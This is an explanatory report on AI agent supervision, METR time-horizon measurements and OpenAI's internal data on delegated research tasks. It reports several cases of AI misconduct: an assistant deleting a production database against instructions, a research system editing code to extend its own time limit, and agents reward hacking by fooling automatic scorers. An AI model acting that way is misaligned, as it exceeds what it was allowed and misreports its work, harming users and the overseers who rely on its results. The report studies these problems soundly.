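# Can AI systems be trusted to work without human supervision, and how would we measure it from one model generation to the next?

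## What would it mean to trust an AI system to work unsupervised?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly using tools, for example to run code, edit files or send messages. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent given an instruction plans some steps, carries out the first, reads the result and continues from there, sometimes for hours without supervision. OpenAI added an "agent mode" to ChatGPT in 2025, and by 2026 people were using agents in their daily work.

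How much an AI system can do without a person checking it changes over time, because developers release a new model every few months. Each new model, or model generation, behaves somewhat differently from the one before it, so a judgement about last spring's model may not hold for this autumn's.

Supervision means any human checking of an agent's work. Agents are harder to supervise than older machines because, as Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from July 2026, people delegate more to them. People have long delegated single actions to devices, as when a seat belt restrains a passenger or a sensor takes a measurement. Someone who gives an agent a goal also delegates discretion, meaning the judgement about which procedure to follow. A supervisor therefore has to check the choice of procedure as well as its execution.

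### One bug fix under four forms of supervision

Suppose an online shop's software charges tax twice on some orders. A developer tells an agent to find and fix the bug, then release the corrected version to the live site. The agent searches the code, reproduces the bug, edits a file, runs the tests and releases the new version.

The developer could approve each action. The agent waits for a yes before every command, so she can refuse one that would delete customer records. But she has to answer many prompts, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking yes stop paying attention to what they approve. Each prompt also shows one step without the overall plan, and edits that are each harmless can add up to a wrong fix. Many tools offer an auto-approve setting, which lets the agent act without asking.

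She could instead let the agent run freely while she follows its log, and step in when something looks wrong. An intervention is a correction, redirection or stop made while the agent is working. It depends on her noticing the problem in time, and the agent may work faster than she can read. Passi and Singh observe that a pause button helps only a person who can tell what the agent has done and when to press it.

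A third possibility is to ignore the run and read the finished change before it goes live. Programmers already check one another's work this way, and it takes far less attention than watching the run. But it can miss a bad method behind a good-looking output. At a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed. The team discovered the error only when they went back over the agent's steps. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The tax fix could likewise pass its tests if the agent wrote a special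 case for the orders in the test suite and left every other order overcharged.

Last, she could let the release go out and audit every change, or a sample, afterwards. An audit cannot prevent the first overcharge, but it limits how long the overcharging lasts if someone can make sense of the record. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a small puzzle about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages before reaching an answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

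Most real arrangements mix these forms and also set limits before the work starts. For example, the developer might let the agent edit and test freely but withhold the password for publishing. Unlike a check, this restricts what the agent can do, so she has less left to check.

### Four things to fix before the question has an answer

"Can an AI system be trusted?" has no answer until someone specifies the task, the error rate they will tolerate, the damage an error does, and who checks what.

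The first thing to specify is the task, because success at one kind of work is weak evidence of success at another. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged" because the same system may answer expert-level science questions but fail to recover from a basic error in a long workflow.

Tolerable error rates differ by many orders of magnitude between tasks. A person who wants ten ideas for a birthday party can put up with four bad ones, but the US Federal Aviation Administration works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

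Damage varies within a single task as well as between tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. How much of that harm occurs depends on how the system is supervised. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that the chance of harm given a failure equals the chance that the system executes the failed output. For example, nobody is overcharged because of a wrong fix if a reviewer rejects it before it runs.

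A simple formula ties the four together:

expected harm per task = *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent makes an error on the task, *d* is the detection rate (the share of errors that a supervisor finds before they do damage), and *L* is the average damage from an undetected error. Suppose, for the tax fix, that the agent gets 2 fixes in 100 wrong, a reviewer catches three-quarters of the wrong ones, and a bad release costs $10,000. Expected harm is 0.02 × 0.25 × $10,000, or $50 per fix. Without the reviewer it is $200. If the shop has decided that it can bear $100 per fix, the agent may do this job only with a reviewer. If the same agent fixes a misspelt label, where an error costs $200, expected harm is $4 without a reviewer, so no review is needed. For the code that handles card payments, where an error might cost $1 million, expected harm is $5,000 even with the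 reviewer.

An agent's scope of trust is the set of tasks it may do under a stated supervision arrangement while expected harm stays below a stated limit. Each arrangement has its own scope, which depends on the supervisor as well as the agent. Replacing a careful reviewer with a hurried one shrinks the scope even if the model is unchanged. The formula also gives the highest error rate the shop can tolerate. If the limit is $100 and a wrong fix does $10,000 of damage, the shop can tolerate one wrong fix in 100 from an unsupervised agent and four in 100 from an agent whose reviewer catches three out of four errors.

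Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% can still have a good average. A limit on expected harm has the same weakness, since expected harm is also an average. A company that one very bad release would bankrupt also needs a limit on worst-case harm, and the surest way to enforce it is to keep the agent away from anything that could cause that much harm.

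### Capability, reliability and authorised conduct

People use "trustworthy" for at least three properties that can come apart.

Capability is whether the agent can do the task. Researchers usually measure it as an average success rate on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. Some express it as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

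Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent behaves, and how bounded its failures are. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails on specific, known tasks from one that fails at random just as often. For example, two agents might each fix 90 bugs out of 100. One fails on every bug that involves time zones and on nothing else, so the developer can send those to a colleague and accept the rest without checking them. The other fails on ten bugs that nobody can identify in advance, so somebody has to check all 100. The two agents have the same capability score, but the first saves much more work. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that reliability is independent of capability, in the sense that a less capable system can be dependable within a narrow range while a highly capable one is erratic. Whether the two rise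 together in practice has to be measured.

Authorised conduct means the agent stays within what its user allowed. In 2025 an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database (the live data on which a service runs) against its instructions. In 2024 the company Sakana AI introduced "The AI Scientist", a system for automating research. When its experiments ran past the time limit the experimenters had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Passi and Singh interpret this as bypassing a constraint rather than complying with it. Finding and rewriting the line that sets the limit takes some programming skill, so a more capable agent has more ways to exceed its authority.

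Rabanser and colleagues count compliance with constraints as one part of reliability. Arguably the two should be kept separate, because an agent can break a rule consistently. For example, it might fix the tax fault correctly every time but always publish at noon, although the developer told it to wait until evening. Taking away its permission to publish would prevent this, but more practice at fixing bugs would not.

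### Levels of autonomy

Engineers were grading how people and machines divide work long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how an operator and a computer should share control of remote underwater vehicles. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), their work is the origin of a ten-level scale of automation that later writers adapted many times.

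A machine can do one part of a job alone and need help with another, which a single ladder doesn't show. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. In the tax example, the agent might gather logs and diagnose the fault alone, propose a fix for the developer to accept, and have no power to release anything.

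Among the scales for AI agents, the one from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, goes by the role left to the user. Applied to the bug fix, its five levels look like this:

| Level | User's role | What happens in the bug fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The developer hunts for the fault; the agent completes code and answers questions on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the work, and the developer can take over the agent's part at any time |
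| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for preferences, such as whether the fix should also cover old orders |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and asks only for a missing password or a yes before release |
| 5 | Observer | The agent fixes and releases; the developer can read the log or pull an emergency off-switch |

*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels of autonomy, AL0 to AL4, and relates each to a range on the Sheridan and Verplank scale. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several such scales, most agents today are not fully autonomous.

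Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A capable agent can run at level 1 if its developer makes it ask before each step, and a crude one can run at level 5 on a narrow, simple job. A level therefore describes how an agent is supervised without showing that the arrangement is justified. To test that, they propose first running the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it misses a chosen success threshold, human involvement is added step by step until it passes, and the least involvement it needs determines its level. This test specifies the tasks, the error rate and the supervision arrangement, but it leaves out damage, since a formatting slip and a deleted database count equally as failures. They also suggest that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may run. Under this scheme, a change of model could invalidate the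 certificate, so trust would not carry over automatically from one model generation to the next.

### Three views of what better models do to supervision

Researchers disagree about what happens to the supervisor's job as models improve.

On one view, AI systems will need less human supervision as they improve, because a better model makes fewer mistakes and a less expert person can catch them. Mitchell and colleagues reject this view but set out several arguments for it: that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete; that better explanations and logs will make checking easier; and that training models to behave as people want will eventually make vigilant oversight unnecessary. Feng and colleagues add that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, intervening may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided by itself. They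 suggest that this might be shown in particular cases, but do not measure it.

The opposing view is that supervision gets harder as models improve, because people give better models larger tasks, on which the remaining errors are rarer and subtler. This view goes back to the automation of factories and cockpits. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of jobs in which operators have very high responsibility but very little to do. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined process plants whose designers expected a human to take over in abnormal conditions. As Mitchell and colleagues restate the irony, the more the automatic system does, the more the operator's skill and awareness decay, so the operator is least ready when most needed. Passi and Singh extend the point to AI agents, arguing that an agent that is right most of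 the time makes its supervisor complacent.

Mitchell and colleagues also reply to the comparison with search engines, arguing that a search engine returns documents for the reader to judge, whereas an agent's supervisor has to authorise actions while keeping track of a long plan already under way. They also suspect a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and tired supervisors approve whatever reads fluently, so training may favour plans that are easy to approve without much scrutiny. This mechanism is plausible, but it comes from a position paper, and some of the evidence presented with it concerns people writing essays or chatting with a model rather than supervising agents.

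A third view is that the skill changes in kind. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote in 2000 that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it, and that it can put new coordination demands on the operator. In the fruit-fly laboratory, for example, the lead researcher checked a task about leg movements by first looking at a simple plot of the tips of a left and a right leg. A walking fly's legs alternate, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase, and if they don't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. He could make this check without redoing the analysis, but he had to know flies well enough to ask for that plot. He could also still miss an error. An agent that moves data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one, can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look fine.

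Much of the disagreement comes from holding different things fixed, as the tax-fix example shows. The old model got 2% of fixes wrong and the reviewer caught three-quarters of the errors, which left $50 of expected harm per fix. If a new model gets only 0.5% of the same fixes wrong and the reviewer still catches three-quarters of the errors, the expected harm falls to $12.50. If the remaining errors are so subtle that she catches only a fifth of them, it is $40, and most of the gain is lost. If her employer then gives the agent bigger jobs, where a mistake costs $20,000 instead of $10,000, the expected harm rises to $80, which is worse than before the upgrade. To bring it back to $50, she would have to catch half the errors, on larger and less familiar changes. The expertise this takes is the skill demand: what a supervisor needs to know to reach a fixed quality of result with a given model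 on a given kind of task.

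## How long a task can current models finish alone on tests?

The best-known measure of how much an agent can do without help is METR's time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, usually reports each agent's horizon at success rates of 50% and 80%. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a professional two hours.

The figure measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run by itself, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that tracks these results. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people, partly because they often write the code in one go and look fewer things up.

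### How METR measures a time horizon

The first step is to time people on the test tasks. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and an automatic scorer that checks whether an attempt succeeded. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts, and that METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one slow attempt. If three engineers need 20, 40 and 80 minutes, the geometric mean is 40 minutes (the cube root of 20 × 40 × 80), while the ordinary average is about 47.

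Like the agent, these people start each task without knowing the code. Someone who already knew it would be faster, so METR suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

The second step is to run the agent, which is the model connected to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages the loop in which it acts. METR tests and adjusts the agent on a small set of practice tasks, then runs it six independent times on each task in the main set. Every run has a limit on time and the amount of text the model may process.

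The third step is to fit a curve that relates success to human time. METR's original method uses logistic regression, with a separate curve for each agent:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds at it, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A larger *α* means a more capable agent. The slope *β* determines how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer, with each doubling of *t* multiplying them by the same factor. METR gives each task in a large family of similar tasks less weight so that these families don't dominate the fit.

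The last step is to read the horizon off the curve. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't help predict which tasks will fall into which group.

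METR counts work as one task if it couldn't easily be split among several people, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems therefore count as a thousand one-hour tasks. An agent that works through them overnight may need only a short horizon, but at 99% success per problem it would get about ten wrong.

### The series, and the update of November 2026

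*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the main results in METR's series. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 raised that to 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 to 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 to 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to 12 hours in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

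The growth has sped up. In its first dataset, which covered 2019 to 2025, METR found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months. People close to the work did not expect this. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, and she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026).

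METR published its next large update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evaluations of public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The exponential growth continues on tasks that a program can score.

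Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. It also asked them to grade philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It is unclear how these two results fit together. An evaluation may not have to be useful to clear the bar, or the first result may come mainly from older models. Either way, the models seem to have improved at designing evaluations without yet producing one that METR would want to use.

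One likely reason for the gap is how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. A program that can score results can also reject bad ones before release, which leaves less for a human reviewer to do. Human supervisors are most needed for tasks that no program can check, which are also the tasks with the least evidence of progress. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

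### What unsupervised use would need

The shop with the tax bug could tolerate one wrong fix in 100 from an unsupervised agent, so it needs to know the 99% horizon on that kind of task. For the misspelt label, the same limit of $100 per fix would allow a wrong result half the time, so the 50% horizon would be the right figure.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result. If the scorer wrongly rejects correct answers on two tasks in 100, even a perfect agent scores 98%.

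The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the measure's main weakness is its 50% success rate, which he considers a low bar with no bearing on reliable performance. He adds that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR replies to the general point that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. That is a reasonable guess about how fast the 99% horizon grows, but it doesn't establish how long that horizon is now.

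Published figures leave much uncertain about how long a task current models can finish alone. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

If METR's logistic curve holds all the way down to very short tasks, 99% success corresponds to tasks of about 7 seconds. The curve gives even odds of success at 289 minutes and four-to-one odds at 27 minutes, so the odds rise by half each time the task length halves. Reaching 99-to-one odds takes a little over 11 halvings from 289 minutes.

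The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a model in which an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. The agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life, as in radioactive decay. With a half-life of 289 minutes, the risk is about 0.24% per minute, so the total risk reaches 1% after about four minutes.

| Success rate | Logistic curve through both published points | Constant failure rate fitted to the 50% point |
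|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 93 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 44 min |
| 95% | 2 min | 21 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 min |

At 99% success, the half-life model gives about four minutes and the logistic curve gives seven seconds, a difference of nearly 40 times. A developer might hand over a four-minute edit, but hardly anyone has seven-second jobs worth delegating. The logistic curve matches METR's 80% horizon of 27 minutes by construction, but no single failure rate lets the half-life model match both that figure and the 50% horizon. When fitted to the 50% horizon, it predicts 93 minutes at 80%. Fitting it to the 80% horizon instead gives 73 seconds at 99%, but also a 50% horizon of 84 minutes, less than a third of what METR found.

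The data do not determine the 99% horizon, so the 7-second estimate may be wrong. The logistic curve matches both points because it has two adjustable parameters, and it may not keep its shape so far from them.

The same gap appears in newer figures for Claude Opus 4.6. METR first published horizons of 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, then corrected the 50% horizon to about 12 hours in March 2026. The uncorrected pair gives a 99% horizon of about 9 seconds on the logistic curve and about 13 minutes on the half-life model. On the logistic curve, Opus 4.6 would have three times the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 but only two more seconds at 99%, the level that unsupervised tax fixes require. The comparison is rough because the test suites differ, but it shows that a jump in the 50% horizon need not bring a similar jump in dependable work. There was an earlier sign of this with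 Opus 4.5, which set a record at 50% while its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder.

The two estimates for Opus 4.5 imply different dates for reaching a one-hour 99% horizon. If METR is right about the trend and the 99% horizon doubles every four months, close to the recent pace of the 50% horizon, it would reach one hour in early 2027 starting from four minutes, or in late 2028 starting from seven seconds.

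The half-life model probably does badly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In its simple form, the model assumes that all tasks of the same length carry the same risk of failure, but GPT-5 always succeeded on some two-hour tasks and always failed on others. When an agent can't do certain kinds of task at any length, its success rate stays well below 100% even on short tasks, which shortens its 80% and 99% horizons. A 99% horizon for the whole suite would therefore average over work the agent does almost perfectly and work it can't do at all. The shop needs the 99% horizon for tax fixes, which could be far longer than 7 seconds. It could also be that the agent doesn't get 99 in 100 tax fixes right at any length.

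Some test failures are also harmless. A METR run counts as a failure if the agent runs out of time or gives up, but an agent that gives up on the tax bug releases no code, so nobody is overcharged. The test failure rate can therefore overstate the chance of a wrong release. The size of the overstatement depends on how often the agent fails openly and how often it hands over a wrong fix as finished, and a time horizon does not separate the two.

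### How firm the measurements are

Errors in the human times affect every horizon calculated from them. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR could not get valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value for those. The problem is worse for long tasks, which matter most for the latest models. When METR (2026) announced the current suite, it reported measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and the rest are estimates.

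In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some professionals fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which for Opus 4.5 means anything from about 2 to 11 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger engineers tended to take the harder tasks, but this has not been tested.

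The rate of improvement is known with more certainty than the length of task an agent can handle today. The rate is useful for forecasting, but a supervisor deciding what to delegate needs to know the current length.

The suite is also running out of hard tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model solves and some it doesn't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. As a result, the 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The larger suite did reduce the uncertainty at shorter task lengths. For Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the central estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one.

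Comparing two generations is somewhat safer than relying on either figure alone. Both models attempt the same tasks, so an error in the human completion time tends to shift their horizons in the same direction. Lee concludes that the latest Opus is better than earlier models, but finds it hard to say by how much. He is also unsure whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. However, the model is seldom the only thing that changes. METR selects and adjusts a scaffold for each model, and Marcus suspects that much of the recent progress comes from added tools, such as code interpreters and automatic verification. A company that puts a new model into its old scaffold may therefore not see the gain that METR measured.

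An agent can also sometimes cheat by satisfying the automatic scorer without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches the runs for it by hand and with software that includes language models, and several people then review the suspect runs and settle the scores. Evaluators must still choose how to count the cheats. Suppose an agent passes six of ten runs on eight-hour tasks, but fools the scorer in three of those six. Counting the cheats as successes gives a 60% success rate, so the agent's 50% horizon is probably above eight hours. Counting them as failures gives 30%, so the horizon is probably below eight hours. Dropping those runs leaves three successes in seven, or 43%.

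In June 2026 METR published three different estimates of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can finish alone, depending on how it scored cheating, and it did not consider them robust. Each scoring method has some merit for measuring capability, because an agent that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. For deciding whether anyone needs to check the work, cheating should count as a failure, and a particularly bad one, because the result has already passed the automatic check.

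Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem. In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by a fixed amount, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 2 hours to 4, and this may not be true. The two statisticians re-analyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing log₂(*t*) in the formula with a flexible curve, the same one for every model, that can be steep in some places and flat in others. A second version also estimates each task's difficulty separately. It allows for similar tasks being hard or easy together, and for repeated runs on the same task tending to turn out the same way.

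The fitted curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. To check whether the extra flexibility helped, Nguyen and Fithian fitted the statistical models to part of the data and predicted the rest. Their versions predicted better than the best of METR's methods.

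Part of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes fell in the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability produces a large gain in horizon. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours came where each doubling takes a larger gain in ability. If anything, the horizons of 2023 and 2024 exaggerate the progress of those years compared with what followed. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

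The flat stretch also undermines the 7-second estimate for Opus 4.5. The model's logistic curve shows success rising from 79% on 30-minute tasks to 95% on 2-minute tasks. If tasks across that range are about equally hard, success should hardly change between them, and a straight line drawn through the range is a poor guide to success on shorter tasks. The published 80% horizon of 27 minutes is fragile for the same reason, because where the curve is nearly flat, a difference of a few percentage points in success can move that horizon from 30 minutes to a small fraction of that.

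All of these checks take METR's tasks as given. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so contrived that the graph has almost no bearing on whether AI will replace human workers, and that the people METR timed were too few and too similar to its own staff. Much of his case on realism rests on differences from ordinary work that METR itself had listed. The tasks have to be in a format that a program can score, and they involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with. Few of them require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a mistake. The last difference is the most relevant to supervision, because an agent on a test can usually try something, see it fail and try again, whereas an agent with access to a live customer database may not get a second attempt.

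Models can now complete, unaided and at least half the time, well-specified programming tasks that take a professional most of a day. Two years earlier, they could manage only tasks that take a professional a few minutes. Witkin therefore goes too far in saying that it is hard to name anything of substance the graph shows. But METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Success is harder to define in research, for example. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's staff delegated to them.

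## How much of the test performance carries over to real work?

Much ordinary work lacks the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's test tasks. As Lee points out, a workplace task often depends on other tasks and other people, its goal may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. In AI research, according to the research institute Epoch AI, an agent that can retrain a small language model may still be unable to coordinate five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

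Most of the detailed evidence on real work comes from AI companies, which can record what happens when their staff delegate tasks to agents. These companies sell the agents they are measuring, and nearly all the work is AI research and engineering. But these are tasks that somebody wanted done, and they include the vagueness and broken tools that METR's tests leave out.

### How OpenAI counts successes

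On 6 September and 18 November 2026, OpenAI published reports on how agents perform in its research organisation. For the first, it took tasks from staff sessions with coding agents and grouped them by how long it estimated a person would need. An "agentic classifier", itself an AI agent, judged whether the coding agents had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks for which it could not find a clear "ground truth outcome".

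METR pays people to do its tasks and times them, whereas OpenAI relies on estimated times and an AI system's judgments. Dropping the uncertain cases could also distort the result. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The unclear tasks are probably those whose results are hard to check. METR found agents weaker on such tasks, so the true rate is probably closer to 40% than 60%.

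In the September report, a task could also count as a success if a human had helped. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If 40 out of 100 tasks of that length succeeded, fewer than 20 succeeded without help.

The writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated its methodology for the November report, which also gives more detail and covers more months. So the safest comparison is between months within one report. In the November report, OpenAI estimates that from March to October the share of tasks that agents completed "on their own" rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

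In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That direction matters, because a month later agents working alone still failed to finish about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks.

### Better agents or different tasks?

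The success rate may have doubled because agents improved or because researchers gave them more of the work they were already good at. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what people delegate may account for part of the gain. This effect could be large because success rates differ so much between kinds of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI's summary with two that the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) takes from the same report.

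| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments in which to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users | 25% |

If researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, and monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to three-fifths, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% with the same model. That 21-point increase is nearly as large as the one OpenAI found for two-to-four-hour tasks.

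OpenAI's September report describes a similar shift. In January 2026, research and infrastructure code made up most of what agents produced. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, which resemble the two kinds of work at the top of the table. But researchers were also delegating higher-level work, which probably lowered the success rate at any given task length. Running the March and October models on the same sample of delegated tasks would distinguish between the two explanations.

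Broader categories show a similar spread. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Agents seem to do best at reading something and reporting on it, and worst at building or starting something that other systems depend on. Mistakes in reading and reporting usually do less damage, although missing a fault in a training run can waste days of computing.

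None of these rates comes close to the 99% that the online shop needed for unsupervised tax fixes. TechRadar also reports that agents' work can look finished but contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. The success rates alone don't show how many failures are like this.

OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024, according to Infobae. Staff said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. But some of the researchers also described the agents' output as "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone builds on it at scale.

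People also still choose most of the work, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. OpenAI's success rates therefore come mostly from tasks that a researcher had already judged worth doing, and they don't measure how well the agents choose what to work on, which is one of the harder parts of the job.

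### Sixteen minutes at 80% success

Naam estimates the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimate for OpenAI is about 16 minutes, which he raised above what the company's data show to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, and Naam's estimate there is about nine minutes.

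Naam compares these figures with what benchmarks would predict. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score, and among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubles with about every five extra points. Forecasters use this rule to estimate horizons for models METR hasn't tested. According to Naam, the resulting estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, which implies predicted horizons of about nine hours and six hours. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, overshoots by a factor of more than 100. The project has since revised its forecasts, and it had warned from the start that real work might lag behind the benchmark.

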